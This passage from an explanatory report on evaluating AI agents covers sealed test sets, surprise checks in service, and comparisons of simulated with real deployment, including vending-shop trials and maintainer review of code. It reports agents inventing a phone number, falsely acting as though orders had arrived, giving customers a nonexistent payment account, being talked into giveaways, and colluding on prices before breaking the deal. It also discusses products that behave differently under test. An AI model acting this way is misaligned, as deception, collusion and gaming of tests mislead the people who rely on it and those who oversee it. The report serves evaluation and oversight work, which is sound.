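An independent operator has less reason to overlook a suspicious result because it doesn't rely on developers' fees. But a developer can use any of the four routes without the operator's help, so the operator also needs the skill and access to look for gaming. It has to pay for specialists who can read the logs, and it has to persuade developers to give them access.

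The range must also check that the version it tested is the one customers get. Singh, Nan and colleagues found no guarantee of this on Chatbot Arena. For a boat, staff can compute a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files, and compare it with the fingerprint of boats in service. For an agent on its developer's servers, they can send the same 200 requests to the tested version and to the public service, then compare the answers and failure rates. This catches a large difference but could miss a small one. Staff must also repeat the comparison after each update, which for some agents means every few weeks.

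A matching fingerprint wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars in the laboratory had the same software as the cars on the road.

#### Surprise checks in service

Hidden checks during ordinary use can catch a product that behaves differently in tests. A purchasing agent's customer, for example, could agree to have staged requests mixed into the agent's ordinary work. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 0.5% of requests on the range but in 5% at work. With 120 staged requests and an alarm at three violations, the check would catch this about 94% of the time. An agent with a 0.5% rate in both places would set off a false alarm about 2% of the time.

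The staged requests need suppliers who have agreed to take part and someone to cancel the orders before goods or money move. Few customers will arrange this unless a contract or regulator requires it. The agent may also recognise a badly made request, so staged requests should closely resemble real ones. For the workboat, the harbour master's launch could stage a crossing on a working day without telling the operator, but only at a distance that leaves the launch room to get clear.

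### Challenging a secret test

A developer that fails a secret test can fairly object that no outsider can repeat the test or check it for mistakes. The audits make this a serious objection. OpenAI and other researchers could find flaws in SWE-bench Verified because they had access to its tasks. On a secret test, a seller could lose a contract because of a mistyped delivery date in a scenario it never sees.

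Secrecy doesn't have to be permanent, though. A range could handle it like this:

1. Before the test, the range publishes the pass criteria, the method for drawing scenarios, a few retired examples and a digital fingerprint of the secret set.
2. During the test, staff keep full logs. They also archive the tested version, or the developer agrees to keep it running unchanged.
3. If the developer disputes a verdict, a reviewer whom both sides accept examines the scenario and the log in confidence. If the scenario is faulty, the range drops it for every entrant and recalculates the results.
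4. After six months, the range retires the set and publishes it. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the staff haven't changed a scenario, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the archived version.

Keeping scenarios sealed until publication requires a new set twice a year and a paid reviewer. Until each set is published, buyers still have to trust the range and the reviewer. When a decision can't wait six months, a second laboratory could run the same sealed set independently before anyone announces a verdict. That would expose errors in running the test but not errors in the scenarios themselves, such as a mistyped delivery date, so someone who didn't write the scenarios should first try to solve them by hand.

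## Judging whether results hold in open deployment

A fair reviewer with a sealed set of scenarios can establish what an AI purchasing agent did on the test range. The manufacturer that buys the agent wants to know how it will handle next month's real orders. To measure how well range results transfer to those orders, testers need to record a prediction and compare it with what happens.

### Two checks on a prediction

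Imagine that five purchasing agents go through the same range, and that five groups of similar firms then use them for 1,000 orders each. The staff read every order in both settings and apply the same definition of failure. These are invented results:

| Agent | Failure rate predicted by the range | Failure rate in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| B | 1% | 3% |
| C | 2% | 7% |
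| D | 3% | 6% |
| E | 4% | 12% |
| **Average** | **2.1%** | **5.9%** |

One check is whether the agents that did better on the range also did better at work. Five agents make ten pairs, and the range ranked nine of them correctly. It reversed only C and D, and the difference between 70 failures and 60 could easily be due to chance. A common measure, Kendall's tau, subtracts the number of wrong pairs from the number of right ones and divides by the total, which gives (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0. With only five agents, a random ranking would still score at least 0.8 about 4% of the time.

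The other check compares predicted failure rates with actual ones. Agents failed 2.8 times as often in deployment as the range had predicted. A buyer could still have used the results to choose correctly between A and E, but one who could tolerate a failure rate of at most 1% would have bought A and got 1.5%.

A range can also pass the second check and fail the first. If the deployment rates had been 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the average would have matched the prediction exactly, but the ranking would have been reversed.

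Multiplying the next agent's predicted rate by 2.8 works only if that agent and its users resemble these five. Even among these five, the right multiplier for D was 2.

Both checks are harder if firms buy only agents with a predicted rate below 2.5%. Nobody then learns how D and E would have performed, so firms could be rejecting good agents without knowing it. To find out, a firm could let a rejected agent draft orders while an employee places the real ones, then count the drafts that break a rule.

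### Crash tests and real crashes

Car safety has some of the best evidence on whether test results hold on the road, because many models undergo the same test and millions of people then drive them. In a 2011 study, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared the institute's side-impact ratings with driver deaths. The risk of dying in a left-side crash fell with each step up in rating. Compared with drivers of cars rated "poor", drivers were 49% less likely to die in cars rated "marginal", 64% less likely in "acceptable" cars and 70% less likely in "good" ones.

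Teoh and Lund adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, because heavier cars protect their occupants better and older drivers are more fragile. They couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. If cautious people tend to buy highly rated cars and crash at lower speeds, some of the 70% is due to the drivers. The study also concerns what happens to people in a crash, while a test of driving software has to predict whether the crash occurs at all, which depends much more on other road users.

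Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in 2022 that cars with emergency braking that detects pedestrians had about a quarter fewer crashes with pedestrians. But she found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lights, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. The IIHS ran its pedestrian test in daylight until it added a night test in 2022. Before then, a car could earn a high rating while offering little protection in the dark, when about three-quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen.

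Cicchino found this gap by splitting the crashes by lighting, speed and manoeuvre. It would not have been visible in the average benefit. Testers on an agent range could look for similar gaps by splitting failures by type of order or supplier.

### Robotaxis, drones and ships

Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. At the average American rates that RAND used, human drivers would cause about 44 injuries and 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the record is long enough to support a claim about injuries but not about deaths. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers matched the roads and corrected for minor crashes that human drivers never report.

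A good record on the road is weak evidence that the earlier track tests were any good. Waymo also used simulation, road trials with safety drivers and many software updates, so its cars might have done just as well with a worse track. To test the track's predictions, researchers would need to compare the failure rate predicted for a particular software version with that version's later crashes per mile. They would need the same figures from several companies that had used the same test to check whether it ranked their systems correctly.

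One useful drone case is the insurer that tested at the Virginia site before inspecting claims in sparsely populated areas. A fair check would compare lost radio links and forced landings per flight hour at the site and during the inspections. A record without injuries wouldn't be enough to show that the test results held, because a falling drone is unlikely to hit anyone in such areas. GAO's audit suggests that few other approvals could be checked this way.

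Ships need the same pair of records, with incidents counted per hour under way. The IMO's planned trial period for its voluntary code would be a good time to collect them. Each flag state could record which range trials each approval relied on and what failure rate they implied, then ask the shipowner for a yearly count of near misses and human takeovers.

### A simulated vending business and real shops

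Andon Labs has tested AI agents in a simulated business and then in real ones, so its work is unusually informative about whether simulated results hold in real use. The company's founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), described the first simulation in *Vending-Bench*. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day to run a vending machine, and had to order stock by email and set prices. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers.

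A formula simulated the customers. For each product, a language model set a normal price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, a price 20% above normal would cut sales by 30%. The program then adjusted sales for the day, month, weather and range of products, and added some random variation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once for five hours ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. In its shortest run, it acted as though orders had arrived when they hadn't, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

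#### The office shops

Anthropic then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers, goods and money were real. Andon Labs played the wholesaler and restocked the shelves, and the agent's emails reached no one outside the experiment.

The shop lost money, mostly in ways the formula could not have revealed. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods over the office chat system. The agent offered a staff discount although nearly all the customers were staff, agreed to stop, and brought the discounts back within days. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The simulated customers responded only to price, so the simulation had never tested whether the agent could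 refuse requests for favours.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent got records of its customers and item costs, and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The business grew to three cities, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

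Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, so the second was a poor check on the first.

New failures appeared as the old ones became rarer. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. The shop agent also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A mock company without employment or commodity law won't expose mistakes like these, and its designers are unlikely to think of including the onion ban.

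Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock. Beam AI, a software company, says the business lost more than $1,000 within three weeks. An agent that could make a profit selling to Anthropic's employees could still lose money with different customers.

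#### Shops open to the public

By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, which are not typical customers (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). Another problem was that agents sometimes took into account that they were in a simulation, which AI Engineer (2026) reports as a reason the company moved to real customers.

Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in 2026 with $100,000 and a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna, the agent in charge, forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's summary of a local news report. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna lost track of an attendance policy it had written, then dismissed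 an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm does little better. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Vending-Bench left that cost out of the score, so a simulated profit could have been a loss in practice.

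In the newest trial, three of the strongest available models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each ran five real online businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business. All 15 businesses lost money, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Average loss per business | Sales across five businesses | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
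| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | $697.91 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | $128 |

Astra came first by doing very little, and even turned away paying customers. Ranking by profit over three days rewards caution, and three days is a short time to build any business, so this order may be a poor guide to who would do best over a year. Still, the results suggest that the first simulation left out the need to attract customers. Its customers arrived every day without being persuaded, whereas all 12 real sales came through paid advertising.

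#### How well the simulation predicted

These trials can't measure how well results transfer from simulated to real shops, because the models, tools, products and customers all changed between them, and nobody ran the same set of models in matched simulated and real shops. Vending-Bench agents did show one kind of failure that real shop agents later repeated, losing track of orders and plans over long runs. The benchmark was a poor guide to profit because it included no bargaining, no employees and no need to find customers.

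Andon Labs has since revised the simulation, and the new version is closer to the real shops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a simulated year, far more than the best models. That is a much higher standard than beating one inexperienced person, as in 2025. The agents' real businesses could fall short of the new score too, and comparing the two would require using the same model in both settings.

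### When maintainers judge the code

Software offers a cleaner comparison because the same code change can be tested automatically and reviewed by a maintainer, who looks after a project's code and decides whether to accept changes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, examined changes that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check whether a change fixes a software problem (METR, 2026).

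METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from an AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so human judgment is noisy too, and no test could predict it perfectly.

To allow for the noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark's, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had untidy code or ignored the project's standards, while others broke something else or didn't really solve the problem.

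The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly. That result is much weaker, because the margin of error includes zero and the difference shrinks when METR leaves out models that weren't the best of their time. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than Anthropic's models', so a ranking by automatic tests could differ from a ranking by maintainers.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the change. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. The method is still useful, and a purchasing range could apply it by mixing 200 orders that passed its checking program with 50 that people placed, then asking experienced buyers which ones they would have approved.

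### Open-world evaluation

Some tests give an agent a real job outside the test range. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call these open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They usually consist of one or a few long tasks involving real services or customers. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and the researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

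Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate how well an agent would do in real work. If a task is precise enough to grade automatically, developers can also train an agent for it, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. But an agent can also fail a benchmark because it meets a CAPTCHA or because the test's budget runs out. In a real job, someone could complete the CAPTCHA in a minute and pay for more computing.

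For their first test, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The method had these steps:

1. They defined success as publication of the app, since they wanted to measure how well the agent handled Apple's process rather than how well it programmed.
2. They ran two rehearsals to find faults in the set-up, stopping before submission so as not to burden Apple's reviewers.
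3. They gave the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, its own computer and accounts, and told it that it was being evaluated.
4. They checked on it daily and recorded every human intervention and the reason for it.
5. They read the logs, published them, and reported the cost.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which couldn't find a password it had already received. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

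When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent invented one. This was visible in the logs but would not have been clear from the successful outcome alone. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple approved the app anyway, so even real-world acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality.

The agent was tested only once, and one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Showing at the same confidence that it succeeds more than 90% of the time would take 29 successes in a row and cost about $29,000. Doing those runs one after another would take most of a year, and Apple might change its process in the meantime. Other researchers also can't repeat the test exactly, and a later agent may find a description of it online.

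Kapoor and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that one success is enough to warn people that something has become possible, and they told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it. Other researchers can also check the conclusions against the published logs, even if they can't reproduce the run. This is a good defence of the method as an early warning, but a manufacturer that wants to know how often an agent will order the wrong part still needs the range's hundreds of runs.

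The two methods work well together. A firm could let an agent handle one real purchase from first request to delivery, read the whole log, and turn each surprise into a test scenario. Range staff would then measure how often the agent fails in each one.

### What breaks transfer

A prediction based on range tests can be right when it is made and wrong six months later, partly because users and software change. *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporters asked for things that Anthropic's employees had not, and a purchasing agent that moves from an engineering firm to a hospital will meet different habits, abbreviations, priorities and software. Testing on a fixed copy of an app measures success only in that copy, so *OpenApps* provides six simulated apps whose appearance and content testers can change. If moving a button changes an agent's failure rate, the rate measured on one layout won't transfer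 to another.

Adversaries change their behaviour in response to the agent, and sometimes they lose interest. Anthropic's shop did better in its second phase partly because employees had tired of pressing it for discounts. Counting only losses can therefore mislead. If 8 of 40 attempts to cheat an agent succeed in one quarter and 4 of 10 in the next, the number of losses halves even though the agent has become twice as easy to cheat. Firms should try to record failed attempts as well.

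A model update can immediately make an old prediction irrelevant. If other things change at the same time, it is also hard to learn from deployment what the update did. Anthropic replaced the model, instructions and tools during its second phase, so its results don't show how much each change helped. A seller could give an update to a random half of its customers and leave the rest on the old version for a month. If failures rise only among customers with the update, the update is the likely cause.

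Interaction among agents is harder to anticipate, because one agent's results can change when someone else's agent changes. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an August 2026 test in which three models ran competing simulated vending machines and could email each other. The models began to coordinate prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A test with a single machine would not have revealed the collusion or the broken deal.

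Reid and colleagues distinguish such settings by who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several may share a marketplace with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A firm has less control in each successive setting. Evidence from a range where one team ran every agent is therefore weak support for release onto the open internet, even if it comes from many runs.

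### Releasing a system and correcting the range

Nobody can list every future user, attack and update, so the first months of deployment must also serve as a test. If range tests predict that a purchasing agent will break a rule in 0.5% of orders, its seller could release it to 20 varied firms for 100 orders each, with a spending limit and suppliers who have agreed to accept cancellations.

#### Limited release

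The prediction implies about 10 violations in the 2,000 orders. The seller and the range should agree beforehand on how many violations would stop the release. If they choose 17, an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would reach that limit by chance about 3% of the time. An agent with a 1% rate would reach it about 78% of the time, and one with a 1.5% rate almost always would. These figures assume that violations are independent, so the staff should check whether most come from one firm or one faulty instruction.

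#### Incident reporting

Customers won't notice every violation. Suppose they report 5 in the 2,000 orders, which makes the agent look better than predicted. The range's staff then read 400 orders picked at random and find 4 violations, or 1%, only one of which a customer had reported. Four violations are too few to show whether the agent does as well as predicted, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Reading the other 1,600 orders at three minutes each would take 80 hours, which is little work compared with the harm that could come from releasing a faulty agent to thousands of firms.

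A range could turn entries in public incident databases into test scenarios. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), for example, lists problems at Andon Market, including false statements about the shop and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents without also counting the days and decisions that went well.

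#### Comparison with the prediction

Suppose the full reading finds 19 violations. That exceeds the limit, so the seller pauses the release. The observed rate is 0.95%, with a 95% range of about 0.6% to 1.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 0.5%.

The staff then sort the 19 violations by cause. Twelve happened when an employee changed a request after the agent had started on it, which no scenario on the range included. The other 7 are consistent with the 10 that the range predicted, so its estimate was reasonable for the situations it staged, and the error came from the one it left out. If the 19 violations had been spread across situations the range had staged, the staff would have looked for the error in the simulated employees or the scoring program.

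#### Revision of the range

The staff add changed requests to the range, at the frequency they found in the 2,000 orders, and the seller repairs the agent. The staff also keep the old scenarios, since the repair could have broken something that used to work. They then make a new prediction for the repaired version.

The staff have to check that prediction on new data, as they would with a corrected simulator. Here the new data are orders from firms that took no part in the first release. If the prediction holds for another 20 firms, the seller can extend the release to 200 and raise the spending limit. The range should publish each prediction next to the result, including the predictions that were wrong. After a few years it would have a version of the table of five agents with real data, and buyers could use it to judge how far to trust the range's next score.
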